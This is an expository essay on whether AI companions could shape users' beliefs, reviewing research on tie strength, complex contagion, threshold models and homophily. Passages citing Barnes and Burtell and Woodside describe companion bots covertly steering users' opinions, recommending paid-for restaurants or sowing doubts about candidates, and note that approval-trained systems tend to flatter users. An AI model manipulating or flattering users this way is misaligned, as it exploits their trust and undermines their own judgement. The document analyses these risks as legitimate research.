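# AI Companions and Persuasion Through Close Relationships

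## What strong ties, broadcast persuasion and AI companions are

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. People get many of their beliefs from friends, partners and relatives, so an AI that fills a similar role might also shape its user's beliefs. Most research on persuasion, however, has studied broadcast persuasion, in which a source sends one message to many people it has no personal relationship with. Examples include advertisements, party broadcasts and newspaper editorials.

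Suppose a woman's city will soon vote on a new tram line. She reads in a bus shelter advertisement that the line will cost more than it brings in. A close friend tells her the same over dinner, and later that week the chatbot she talks to most evenings does too. All three make the same claim, but the advertiser wrote one text for everyone who passes the shelter, knows nothing about her and cannot reply if she objects. Her friend can reply and knows that she worries about her rent. They have known each other for a long time, so she remembers when the friend was right, and she would rather not quarrel. The chatbot can also reply, and it may be able to draw on months of what she has confided in it. But it has no vote in the city and pays no taxes there, and a company she has never dealt with decides how it behaves.

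In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults about how much they trusted the accuracy of different sources on subjects such as elections, health and climate change. On most subjects, respondents trusted chatbots less than friends and family, experts and online search, but more than social media and traditional news. The survey asked about chatbots in general, not companions, and people can think a source is accurate without changing their minds because of it.

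### Closeness, reach and number of sources

Sociologists call a connection between two people a tie. Mark Granovetter's 1973 article *The Strength of Weak Ties* describes a tie's strength as a combination of the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity between them, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. A strong tie is a relationship with much contact, trust and emotional closeness, such as one with a partner, relative or close friend. A weak tie, such as one with an acquaintance or former colleague, has little of these. A long tie connects two people who share no contacts and would otherwise be far apart in the social network.

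Long ties, which lead out of a group, tend to be weak, but not always. If Ann spends much of her time with Bea and much of it with Carol, Bea and Carol will probably meet, so strong ties tend to sit inside groups where everybody knows everybody. But a sister who emigrated twenty years ago, and whose friends nobody at home has met, is a strong tie and a long one. Some weak ties also stay within a group, such as the tie to a neighbour you only greet on the stairs but who knows all the other neighbours.

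The number of contacts who make a claim is separate from how close they are or how often they repeat it. A husband who repeats a claim every morning for a year is still one source, while five acquaintances who each mention it once are five. For some beliefs and behaviours, the number of contacts may matter more than closeness, because people adopt them only after several of their contacts have, a pattern network researchers call complex contagion. But the number can overstate the evidence, since five colleagues who all repeat what one of them read have only one piece of evidence between them.

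An AI companion only partly fits these categories. It can be close, at least in the sense that its user talks to it often and confides in it a lot. It counts as one contact, however often it repeats itself. Its reach is harder to compare with a person's, because a companion usually shares no friends with its user, yet the same underlying model may be talking that evening with a million other people who don't know one another.

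### How messages reach people and change their minds

The idea that personal contacts stand between the media and the public comes from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. He and two colleagues followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. They expected to find the press and radio influencing voters, but few people switched sides, and many of those who decided late cited conversations with other people. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), which drew on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about their choices in groceries, fashion, films and public affairs. In the "two-step flow", as they called it, newspapers and broadcasts first reach a minority who pay attention to them, the "opinion leaders". These people then pass on what they have learned, with their own interpretation, to friends and relatives who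 paid less attention.

The opinion leaders in Decatur came from every level of society and were not celebrities. A woman whom others consulted about clothes might have no influence on their politics. Later research showed that people get much of their news directly from the media and often use conversation to decide what to make of it, so the two-step flow model describes influence better than it describes the spread of information.

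That distinction corresponds to one in the psychology of persuasion. William McGuire, and after him the political scientist John Zaller, divided persuasion into reception and acceptance. Reception means that the message gets a person's attention and that she understands it. Acceptance means that she then changes her mind. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is the product of the two:

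P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance, given reception)

As a hypothetical example, if half the people who pass an advertisement pay attention to it and 1% of those accept its claim, it persuades 0.5% of passers-by. If a friend has a 95% chance of getting a hearing and a 5% chance of convincing someone who listens, the friend has a 4.75% chance of persuading them. The friend is five times as likely as the advertisement to convince a listener. Even if the friend's arguments were no better than the advertiser's and the listener trusted the friend no more, the friend would still be almost twice as likely to persuade someone, because a friend is harder to ignore.

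People who are more likely to receive a message can also be less likely to accept it. Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely receive the most messages but have firm views that help them resist, while people who ignore politics would be easy to convince but seldom hear the message. He therefore expected those in between to change their views the most in many cases. A study that pays participants to read a text or talk with a chatbot for ten minutes pushes reception close to 100% for everyone. It therefore measures acceptance and misses any advantage a friend or companion has in getting heard in the first place.

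Several factors affect whether people accept a persuasive message. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) discusses a list of them that the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues drew up in 1953. It includes the communicator's trustworthiness and apparent intentions, the message's content (especially its power to stir emotion) and the audience's predispositions. Hovland's group also asked how long a change lasts, because a person may seem convinced but behave as before a week later.

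### What counts as an AI companion, and how many people use one

*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) defines *AI companionship* as an umbrella term for using chatbots to build simulated relationships, including for personal advice, emotional support and role-play. Companies market some apps specifically for this. They advertise Replika as a romantic partner or mentor, and HiWaifu as a "Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend".

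It makes sense to define an AI companion by how a person uses it, because the product's label is a poor guide to its use. ChatGPT is a companion for someone who turns to it as a friend, but not for someone who just has it correct spreadsheets. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, interviewed 30 such users at length, and found that some people confided in ChatGPT and some used Replika as a writing assistant. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analysed a sample of 467 American and British adults who talk with AI for social purposes, of whom 74.9% named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion and 19.7% a dedicated companion app. Many people never set out to find a companion, and *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes emotional support as often arising by accident during an ordinary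 task. Covert AI contacts are a separate case because users mistake them for human friends, lovers or peers.

Estimates of how many people have an AI companion depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before a trial on attachment to AI. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used products made for companionship.

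Enock and Margetts asked more narrowly whether people had ever used an AI companion like those on Replika or Character.AI, and 20.2% said yes. Of those, nearly a third had tried one only once or twice, and about 44% used one at least weekly. These weekly users make up roughly 9% of the whole sample, which is close to the weekly figure from Kirk and colleagues. Both numbers may be somewhat high for the country. Enock and Margetts recruited people through an online panel, and 92.7% of them had used a chatbot at some point. A 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which they cite, put that figure at 58% for the British public.

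Using AI as a companion is common among young people in many countries. In 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few can be using AI as a companion because they have no friends. Nearly half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high in quality, but only 12% of the Poles did, and in most countries the most common rating was in the middle. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers cautioned that their data cannot show which led to the other.

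American estimates of AI companion use depend heavily on the survey's wording. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University, counts 27% of adult internet users as companion users, but its qualifying purposes include amusing oneself. Of these companion users, 31% consider their chatbot a friend, which is about 8% of adult internet users. 59% of the companion users preferred talking with friends and family, and 11% preferred talking with AI. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites one poll in which 13% of American teenagers use generative AI for emotional support and another in which 52% regularly use AI for companionship.

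Using AI for support looks much less common in counts of messages than in surveys of people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. This is consistent with the surveys, because someone who asks ChatGPT for forty recipes and once for comfort is among the third of adults who have used AI for support, but adds only one message to the 1.9%. People who use AI for support weekly or daily matter most for the question of influence, and in Britain they seem to be somewhat under a tenth of adults.

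### The original worry

Relationships played little part in early fears about persuasive AI. By 2020, people concerned with the long-term risks of AI were discussing "persuasion tools", including software that tests which message works on whom, feeds that select what people read, programs that coach a human persuader, and chatbots that a company might first train to keep users engaged and later retrain to convince them of something. In the more moderate version of this view, such tools would improve gradually and defences would improve too, but even a small shift in favour of the tools could strengthen ideologies against their critics and leave a society worse at noticing and solving its problems.

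A year later, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes made them a central part of her essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. She began sceptically, finding no clear example of an easy way to change many people's minds. Canvassing seemed to have small effects, most of the propaganda studies she looked at found shifts of one or two percentage points in vote share, and only about 5% of Americans moved from one party's side to the other's between 2011 and 2017. She also argued from evolution that, because people have long had reason to manipulate one another and to avoid being manipulated, a brief encounter with an untrusted stranger should seldom change how anyone acts.

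Barnes then argued that time limits persuasion today, because someone has to spend hours with each person and campaigns cannot do that. Friends and partners do, and Barnes thought their effect on people's views was "likely much larger", though she admitted that data were hard to get. If AI systems came to spend as many hours with people, as romantic companions, assistants, tutors or therapists, they could have a large effect on opinion without being any better at persuasion than a human. The social users in *Self-Expansion Through AI* already averaged about five and a half hours a week, though the survey had sought out such people and their hours varied widely.

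Barnes defined a companion bot as an AI persona that a developer tailors to one person, who can talk with it as much as he likes. By her definition, there is an even chance that within some months he both forms an emotional bond with the bot and has his opinions affected by it about as much as by a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner. Unlike a human partner's opinions, the bot's are "fully controllable". Barnes gave a 30% chance that such a bot would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but she called her numbers "very made-up".

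Barnes pointed out that even without meaning to influence anyone, a company that trains its system on customers' approval will tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear and so hardens their existing beliefs. If someone did steer the system deliberately, she feared that followers of an ideology would be less likely to leave it and that new followers would learn it with less distortion. In the extreme, she feared that society would split into groups unable to reason with each other. She rated the danger at perhaps a tenth of that from more standard alignment failures, in which powerful AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

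Burtell and Woodside argued in *Artificial Influence* that repeated conversation with one partner builds familiarity, which a persuasive agent can use, often in ways too subtle to work in a single conversation. As evidence that people form such bonds with chatbots, they cited research in which Replika users came quite quickly to share intimate details of their lives. They also cited an in-house study of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, whose sessions averaged 23 conversational turns, compared with nine between people texting each other. Both findings concern attachment and engagement, not changes in belief.

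Burtell and Woodside based the rest of their argument on examples. A celebrity who endorses a product records one advertisement for everyone, whereas a virtual partner talks to one person and can tailor the message to them. If a user asks what to have for dinner, the partner might name a restaurant that pays for the mention. After a televised debate, it might ask what the user thought and then steer the conversation towards doubts about one of the candidates. Burtell and Woodside also pointed out that this would change how opinions spread. In the two-step flow, a campaign persuades some people and must wait for them to persuade their friends, and the message may be garbled or rejected along the way. A campaign that could speak through millions of companions at once would fill the friend's role itself.

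## Why some beliefs need several sources to spread

A campaign that works through a person's closest contact gains most if that contact alone can convince them. One contact is sometimes enough, as when a friend tells someone a football score. But many people will not join a strike, try an unproven medicine or repeat a strange story until several people they know have done so. Sociologists have studied this difference since the 1970s, mostly with mathematical models and mostly for behaviour rather than belief.

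### Weak ties and thresholds

In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) deliberately exaggerated the tendency of close friends to share friends. He assumed that if Ann is close friends with both Bea and Carol, then Bea and Carol always know each other. News can then travel from Ann to Bea through Carol, so Ann's friendship with Bea is not the only route between them. Network researchers call a tie a bridge when it is the only route between two parts of a network. On Granovetter's assumption, almost every bridge must be a weak tie.

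Granovetter illustrated the consequence with a rumour. If a woman tells all her close friends and they tell all of theirs, many people will hear it two or three times because close friends often have friends in common. If people also lose a little enthusiasm at each retelling, the rumour dies out within a few cliques. The same number of retellings among acquaintances would reach far more people. He treated repeat hearings as wasted, and concluded that "whatever is to be diffused" travels further through weak ties than through strong ones.

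One case Granovetter discussed fits this less well. Workers at a textile plant in the American South began to complain of bites from a mysterious insect, followed by nausea and numbness, until the plant shut down. The earliest victims were loners whom hardly anyone named as a friend, while many of the later ones named one another. He relayed the explanation that the symptoms might look odd, so people with a place in the group held back until others had complained.

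Five years later, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter gave that kind of hesitation a mathematical form. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. For example, the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so a cautious man may join a crowd of eighty but not a crowd of ten.

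Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. Now replace the person with threshold 1 by another with threshold 2. The instigator breaks the window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe a mob of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

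r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter suggested that rumours work similarly, since some people need to hear a story from more than one person before they believe it enough to repeat it.

The people in this model follow their thresholds exactly, which real people don't. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let them sometimes act a little early, hang back or drop out. In one version, people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. That was enough to remove most of the unpredictability Granovetter had found, because a gap in the sequence of thresholds no longer kept everyone else from joining. These departures could even start a movement in a group where nobody had a low enough threshold to go first.

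### Several sources and several repetitions

Everyone in Granovetter's square can see everyone else, but in ordinary life people mostly see what their own contacts do. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, put thresholds into networks of that kind. Each person has z contacts and adopts a belief or behaviour once at least a of them have adopted it:

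adopt if (number of contacts who have adopted) ≥ a

If a person adopts a belief once *a* of their *z* contacts have adopted it, their threshold as a share of contacts is *t* = *a*/*z*. Centola and Macy call the spread a simple contagion if *a* is 1, meaning one contact is enough, and a complex contagion if *a* is 2 or more. The same share can occur in either kind. A person who needs one of 8 contacts to adopt and a person who needs six of 48 both have a threshold of one eighth, but only the first can pick up the belief from a single contact.

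Spread also depends on whether contacts who have not adopted a belief count against it. Someone deciding whether to stop dropping litter will notice the neighbours who still drop it, so the more neighbours they have, the more must stop first. But someone who has heard an urban legend from three friends may ignore the others who never mentioned it.

Centola and Macy insist that the number of sources differs from the number of exposures. In a simple contagion, repetition works. If one conversation with a friend has a probability P of convincing someone, and each conversation is a fresh chance, the probability that the friend has succeeded after E conversations is

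1 − (1 − P)^E

In a simple contagion where each conversation independently has a 10% chance of passing on a belief, the probability that a person adopts it is 65% after ten conversations and 88% after twenty. In a complex contagion with a threshold of 2, a person adopts the belief only after hearing it from at least two different sources, so the probability stays at zero even after twenty conversations with the same friend.

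Researchers have proposed four reasons why people might wait for several sources. One is coordination, where the value of an action depends on how many others take it. A worker is much less likely to lose his job for striking with two thousand colleagues than with two. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018), a review of ten years of research, gives the example of a fax machine. If only one friend owns one, hearing him praise it every day doesn't make it much more useful to buy, because there is still only one person to send a fax to.

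Credibility is another reason. Doctors in a classic study were reluctant to prescribe a new drug until they saw colleagues using it, and a surprising story seems less likely to be invented if different people tell it. Centola and Macy expect the need for confirmation to be greatest when the story comes from a distant acquaintance. People also look for legitimacy. They feel less foolish in a new style of clothes, or less nervous at a protest, once several friends have gone first. The last reason is that emotion can build up as people in a crowd respond to one another.

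These reasons do not apply to everything, and the same network can spread one thing well and another poorly. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that HIV spreads quickly through networks of weak ties, but the measures that prevent it have failed to spread through those same networks. One infected partner can transmit the virus, while a change in sexual habits may need the support of several people.

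### A ring of 24 people

The effect of a threshold is easiest to see in a small network, such as 24 people in a circle, numbered 1 to 24, who each know the two nearest people on either side. At each step, a person adopts a belief if enough of their four contacts held it at the end of the previous step, and anyone who holds the belief keeps it.

If the threshold is 1 and only person 1 believes at the start, the belief spreads two places in each direction at every step. Five people hold it after one step, nine after two and 21 after five. The last three adopt it in the sixth step.

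If the threshold is 2, person 1 never converts anyone, because none of his contacts knows a second believer. If person 2 also believes at the start, persons 3 and 24 adopt in the first step because each knows both believers. Person 4 knows only one of the two, person 2, and has to wait for person 3 to adopt. The belief therefore advances one place in each direction per step, and it takes 11 steps to convert everyone.

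If we add a long tie between person 1 and person 13, on the opposite side of the ring, and the threshold is 1, person 13 adopts the belief at once and starts to convert that side. Everyone then believes after 4 steps instead of 6. With a threshold of 2, person 13 hears the claim only from person 1, which is not enough. The far side doesn't change until the belief has spread most of the way round, so the ring still needs all 11 steps.

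Another tie, from person 2 to person 13, does convert person 13 immediately. But the four people around him each know only one believer, so his conversion saves just one step. A further tie, from person 2 to person 14, converts person 14 too. The far side then has two believers next to each other, as the near side had at the beginning, and everyone in the ring believes after 6 steps.

Losing a local tie can hinder a belief's spread more than a long tie helps it. If persons 6 and 7 stop speaking, a belief with a threshold of 2 cannot spread past them from that side, because persons 7 and 8 then each know only one believer. It has to go round the other way, which takes 17 steps. If persons 19 and 20 also stop speaking, the belief stops spreading permanently with 11 people holding it. With a threshold of 1, losing these ties makes no difference.

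Centola and Macy call the number of ties that connect two neighbourhoods the width of the bridge between them. On a ring, a belief that needs a sources needs a bridge of at least

a + (a − 1) + … + 1 = a(a + 1)/2

ties, which comes to one for a threshold of 1, three for a threshold of 2 and six for a threshold of 3. A ring on which everyone has z contacts supplies bridges of z(z + 2)/8 ties. With four contacts that is exactly three, so a belief with a threshold of 2 has none to spare. With ten contacts it is fifteen, and people could exchange some of their local ties for long ones without breaking the chain.

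They then simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight contacts, and moved a growing share of the ties to random places. With a threshold of 1, more random ties always meant faster spread. With a threshold of 2, a moderate number helped, but the belief nearly always died out once about a tenth of the ties were random. With a threshold of 3, it nearly always died out once about 3% were random. The belief always reached either more than 99% of the population or less than 1%.

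Adding a few very influential people did not change this. In one version, 5,000 of the 40,000 people could convert all their contacts without help, but Centola and Macy made everyone else less influential to keep the average the same, so the new converts had more trouble persuading people further out in the network. The result depends on that adjustment, because if enough people can each convince their contacts alone, the process becomes a simple contagion again.

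### Experiments on health forums and invented names

When Centola and Macy wrote, nobody had directly tested whether such behaviours need wide bridges. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". He built six pairs of networks with 98, 128 or 144 members. In one network of each pair, a person's buddies tended to be each other's buddies too. In the other, he shuffled the ties at random but kept each person's number of buddies the same.

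He began by having one member of each network invite their buddies to register for an online health forum that nobody else could find. Whenever someone registered, their buddies got an email about it. After three weeks, an average of 53.8% of the people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38.3% in the random ones, and registration had spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one, and a third email increased the likelihood by a smaller amount. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email came back to the forum, compared with over 30% of those who registered after two and 40% after three.

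This is good evidence that clustering can help a behaviour spread, because Centola assigned people to the networks at random. It is weaker evidence that people need separate sources. Each email a participant received reported a different buddy's decision, so Centola did not test whether two emails from the same buddy would have worked as well. People also did not follow a strict threshold. Some joined after a single email, and more than a third joined even in the random networks. Registering for a forum takes almost no effort, though, and Centola expected people to need more encouragement for a diet or a vaccination.

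*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of how many committed people it takes to overturn an established habit. The researchers divided 194 participants into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a participant and a random partner saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates who always used the same alternative name.

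In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, the attempt failed. A few participants switched but later went back, and on average only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most participants adopted the new name, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, the attempt failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate. The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the tipping point in these groups was somewhere between 21% and 25%.

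Centola and colleagues warned that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point is lower if people remember fewer past encounters and somewhat higher if they are attached to the old habit. An invented name for a face also has little in common with a belief about vaccines. No name is more correct than another, and the only reason to use one is that other people do, so the experiment tests almost nothing but coordination. In the model the researchers fitted to the results, people choose whichever name they expect to earn the best reward, given their last dozen or so encounters. Their choice therefore depends on how often they meet the new name, whether or not it comes from many different people.

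Evidence from outside the laboratory supports a role for several contacts, but findings differ on which contacts work best. In a trial in 200 villages in Malawi, described by Guilbeault and colleagues, researchers trained a few farmers in an unfamiliar planting method. They chose the farmers using a model of complex contagion in some villages and local knowledge in others, and adoption was 56% more likely where they used the model. On the blogging site LiveJournal, people were more likely to join a community if their friends in it were also friends with one another. But in the early growth of Facebook, invitations from several friends worked best when the friends came from separate parts of a person's life. Friends who know one another can reassure a newcomer that he will have company, but they are less useful for checking whether a claim is true, because they may all have heard it from the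 same person.

### What happens when one source is sometimes enough

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2019), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, object that Centola and Macy's conclusion depends on strict thresholds. In most studies, including those that researchers cite as evidence for complex contagion, a fair number of people adopt something when only one of their contacts has. Each further contact who adopts it raises the adoption rate, but by less than a factor of five in the studies that Eckles and colleagues examined.

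Eckles and colleagues' proof uses a ring like the one above, with n people, four contacts each and a threshold of 2. Starting from two adjacent believers, a belief takes about n/2 steps to reach everyone. They then replace the ties between people two places apart with random long ties, so that everyone keeps their next-door neighbours and has on average two long ties. Under a strict threshold, the belief would now get stuck, but they allow a person with one believing next-door neighbour to adopt it anyway, with a small probability q at each step.

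The belief then creeps along the ring, waiting about 1/q steps for each new person on either side. As the stretch of believers grows, so does the number of long ties that lead out of it, and sooner or later two of those ties end at the same distant person. She then has two sources and adopts, and the belief has jumped across the ring. A stretch need not be long for this to happen, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. With 1,000 people, a stretch of about 22 believers will produce one such coincidence on average. The length needed grows only with the square root of n, and Eckles and colleagues prove that the total time grows roughly as

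√n / q

In a large population, this is far less than n/2 unless q is tiny. In a simulation of 1,000 people, the network with long ties was faster once q exceeded 0.0074, a 0.74% chance per step.

Two further results narrow the disagreement. If people keep all their local ties and add long ones, a belief with a strict threshold of 2 spreads in roughly n^(2/3) steps, compared with a number proportional to n on a ring with the same number of ties but no long ones. If people instead replace local ties with long ones, the first few replacements slow the spread, and it speeds up only after roughly √n replacements. Centola and Macy had also found that a moderate number of random ties can help. Eckles and colleagues later simulated contagion on hundreds of real social networks and found that random ties sped it up there too.

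Centola and Macy had also tested probabilistic thresholds, and random ties still slowed the spread and eventually stopped it. But in their version, believers could also lapse, and were more likely to if few of their contacts believed. A belief may therefore depend on clusters if people need others' support to keep it, even if one contact is enough for them to adopt it.

Even a small q can add up over many steps. On the ring of 24 with a threshold of 2, a lone believer converts nobody. But if each of his four contacts has a 5% chance of adopting at every step, one of them will do so after about five steps on average, and everyone else will then adopt under the ordinary threshold rule. Even a chance of 0.0074 per step comes to 52% after a hundred steps. Given enough time, a single persistent source can therefore succeed under a rule that looks like a strict threshold. This holds only if each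 step is an independent chance. Someone who has rejected a friend's claim ten times may have made up her mind, and the next ten attempts would then add little.

Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*, examined how far the answer depends on such details. In their model, an exposure to a believing contact convinces a person with a probability that depends on c, the number of different believing contacts the person has met so far:

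- p₁ if c is at least 1 but below the threshold i
- p₂ if c has reached i

If p₁ and p₂ are equal, the model describes a simple contagion. If p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1, it describes Centola and Macy's strict threshold. Most behavior probably falls between these cases.

In this model, clustered ties reinforce a belief by connecting several believers to the same person, while random ties expose more people to it. If everyone has six contacts and three people start with the belief, a random network exposes 14 new people in the first step, nearly all of them to only one believer. A clustered ring exposes only 6, but some of them hear from two or three believers. Which network spreads the belief better depends on how much more persuasive several believers are than one.

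Wan and colleagues found that random networks spread a behaviour as far as clustered networks or farther in most cases, even when reinforcement made people more likely to adopt it. Under the conditions that favoured them most, clustered networks were ahead by at least 5% in only 22% of the combinations of p₁ and p₂. Their advantage shrank when people had more contacts, when they needed more sources, or when adopters kept influencing others for longer. It was largest when one source almost never convinced anyone and several almost always did. The 22% is a share of possible settings, and nobody knows what share of real beliefs falls within it.

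Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) directly measured the thresholds of 399 participants in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* Each participant could take a safe 100 points or "adopt" a product, which meant drawing a ball from an urn of 40. A blue ball earned 300 points and an orange ball earned none. The researchers varied how many of the visible balls were blue and how many balls were hidden. Participants said whether they would adopt if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had. These peers were other participants who might have seen different information about the urn, so their choices could be useful evidence.

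When all the balls were visible and 90% were blue, people willing to adopt at all waited for 0.30 peers on average. When only half the balls were blue, the average was 1.83. Hiding half the balls in the 90% blue urn raised its average from 0.30 to 1.59, and the share of people who needed one peer or none fell from 82.7% to 35.8%. People looked to more peers when they were less sure what they were getting, which supports part of Centola and Macy's explanation. But the number of peers people needed also varied widely for the same urn, and every urn had some participants who needed one peer at most.

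Lazzaro and colleagues then placed the measured thresholds on a simulated ring of 399 people with four contacts each. Long ties never reduced the spread. They helped most with attractive products, because people with low thresholds adopted the product from a distant contact and started a new cluster of adopters. Less attractive products barely spread beyond the people who started with them, in any network. The experiment covers only one of the reasons to wait for others, though, because the payoff from drawing a ball doesn't depend on how many others do it, and choosing the wrong urn doesn't hurt anyone's reputation.

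### How close the sources are

None of these experiments varied how close people were to their sources. Centola's health buddies were anonymous, the partners in the naming game were strangers, and Lazzaro and colleagues told participants only how many peers had adopted. Most of the models weight every tie equally, so a husband counts the same as a neighbour.

The terms researchers use can blur the difference between being close to someone and hearing from several people. *Spreading Behavior Online*, a summary of the 2010 experiment by Centola's laboratory, the Network Dynamics Group, describes the clustered groups as "strong tie" networks, although their members never talked to each other. *Complex contagions* (2022) explains that strong ties tend to form wide bridges in ordinary life because they cluster together. If someone adopts the opinion of his closest friends, it is hard to tell whether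 he did so because he is close to them or because there are several of them. Centola suspected that affection would add to the effect of clustering, but said that testing this would take new experiments.

Centola and Macy tried giving ties different weights, counting a local tie as 1 and a long tie as one half. They assumed that people who share contacts are close friends, and that one close friend has as much influence as two acquaintances. This made long ties even less useful. But they chose the ratio for convenience. If a wife's opinion carried as much weight as those of three colleagues, she could meet a threshold of three colleagues by herself. Neither the models nor the experiments show how much weight her opinion actually carries.

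Whether one close contact can persuade someone probably depends on why that person is holding back. If a man will join a strike only once it is large, his wife cannot make it large by joining, however much he loves her. She may be able to make a claim credible if he trusts her judgement, but if he suspects that someone has misled her, hearing it from her again will not help. Her approval might be all he needs to wear an odd coat at home, though perhaps not at the office. On this reasoning, one close contact has the best chance with private beliefs that carry little risk and that nobody else needs to share. The same would apply to an AI companion. Researchers have had to measure separately, in studies of real friends and families, whether a single close contact does change people's minds and by how much.

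## How much friends and family change each other

Counting how often friends and relatives agree does not show how much they influence each other. A man who votes the same way as his wife and closest friends may have picked up his politics from them, but he may also have chosen them partly because they agreed with him. Researchers call this tendency of similar people to become connected homophily. The same event may also have affected them all, such as the closing of their town's main factory. The most reliable evidence comes from experiments that change something for randomly chosen people and then look for a change in their friends or family.

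### Why friends resemble each other

The statisticians Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question parents like to ask: would you jump off a bridge if your friend did? Ian might follow his friend Joey off a bridge because Joey's example inspired him. But the two might also have become friends because they both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because they met on roller coasters, which attract thrill-seekers. Or the bridge might be collapsing, so that jumping is safer for both. Holding Joey back will help to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example is the cause.

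A well-known dispute over this problem concerns body weight. *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network Over 32 Years* (Christakis and Fowler, 2007) used records of 12,067 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running medical study in Massachusetts. A person's chance of becoming obese rose by 37% when their spouse became obese and by 40% when an adult sibling did. It rose by 57% when a friend became obese, and by 171% when the two had each named the other as a close friend, according to Time's *Obesity Is Contagious, Study Finds*.

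Christakis and Fowler gave two arguments that friends influence each other's weight. First, they did not find the same pattern among immediate neighbours, who would presumably share a new fast food restaurant. Second, when Ann named Bea as a friend but Bea did not name Ann, Bea's weight predicted Ann's better than Ann's predicted Bea's. One would expect this if people copy those they look up to, whereas a restaurant near both women should affect both alike.

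Shalizi and Thomas showed that these arguments are not enough. Suppose an unrecorded trait, such as a fondness for eating out, both brings people together and affects their weight. Joey's weight last year is then a clue to how much he likes eating out and, because he and Ian are friends, to how much Ian does too. Joey's past weight therefore helps predict Ian's weight this year, even if neither friend affects the other. Controlling for Ian's own past weight does not remove the problem. Researchers would have to measure the trait itself, or at least the part of it that shapes either friendships or weight.

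To test the argument about one-sided friendships, Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who never influenced one another. Each person had a hidden trait, tended to befriend people with similar values of that trait, and changed over time only because of it. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, a standard analysis still found the kind of difference between the two directions of a one-sided friendship that Christakis and Fowler had taken as a sign of influence. The economists Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher had already made the same point in 2008 with real data on American teenagers. Using a similar method, they found that acne, headaches and even height appeared to spread between friends.

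Friendships also end, often because people grow apart. *The “Unfriending” Problem* (2010) examines the bias this creates in long studies, where the friends who remain are disproportionately those who stayed alike. Obesity may still spread between friends, but researchers cannot tell whether it does from records of who became obese, and when, unless they make strong assumptions.

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, estimated how large the error can be. They followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger for about five months after the launch of a mobile service called Yahoo! Go. In an early comparison, users with at least one friend who had adopted the service were nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen users without one. Aral and colleagues then matched each of these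 users with someone who had no such friend but was equally likely to have one, based on 46 characteristics including location, phone and the kinds of web pages they read. After this matching, users with a friend who had adopted the service were about three times as likely to adopt it.

Over the whole period, influence could explain at most 49.8% of adoption among users with an adopting friend. Simpler methods had overestimated influence by 300% to 700%. Even 49.8% may be too high, because friends can resemble each other in ways the 46 characteristics don't cover.

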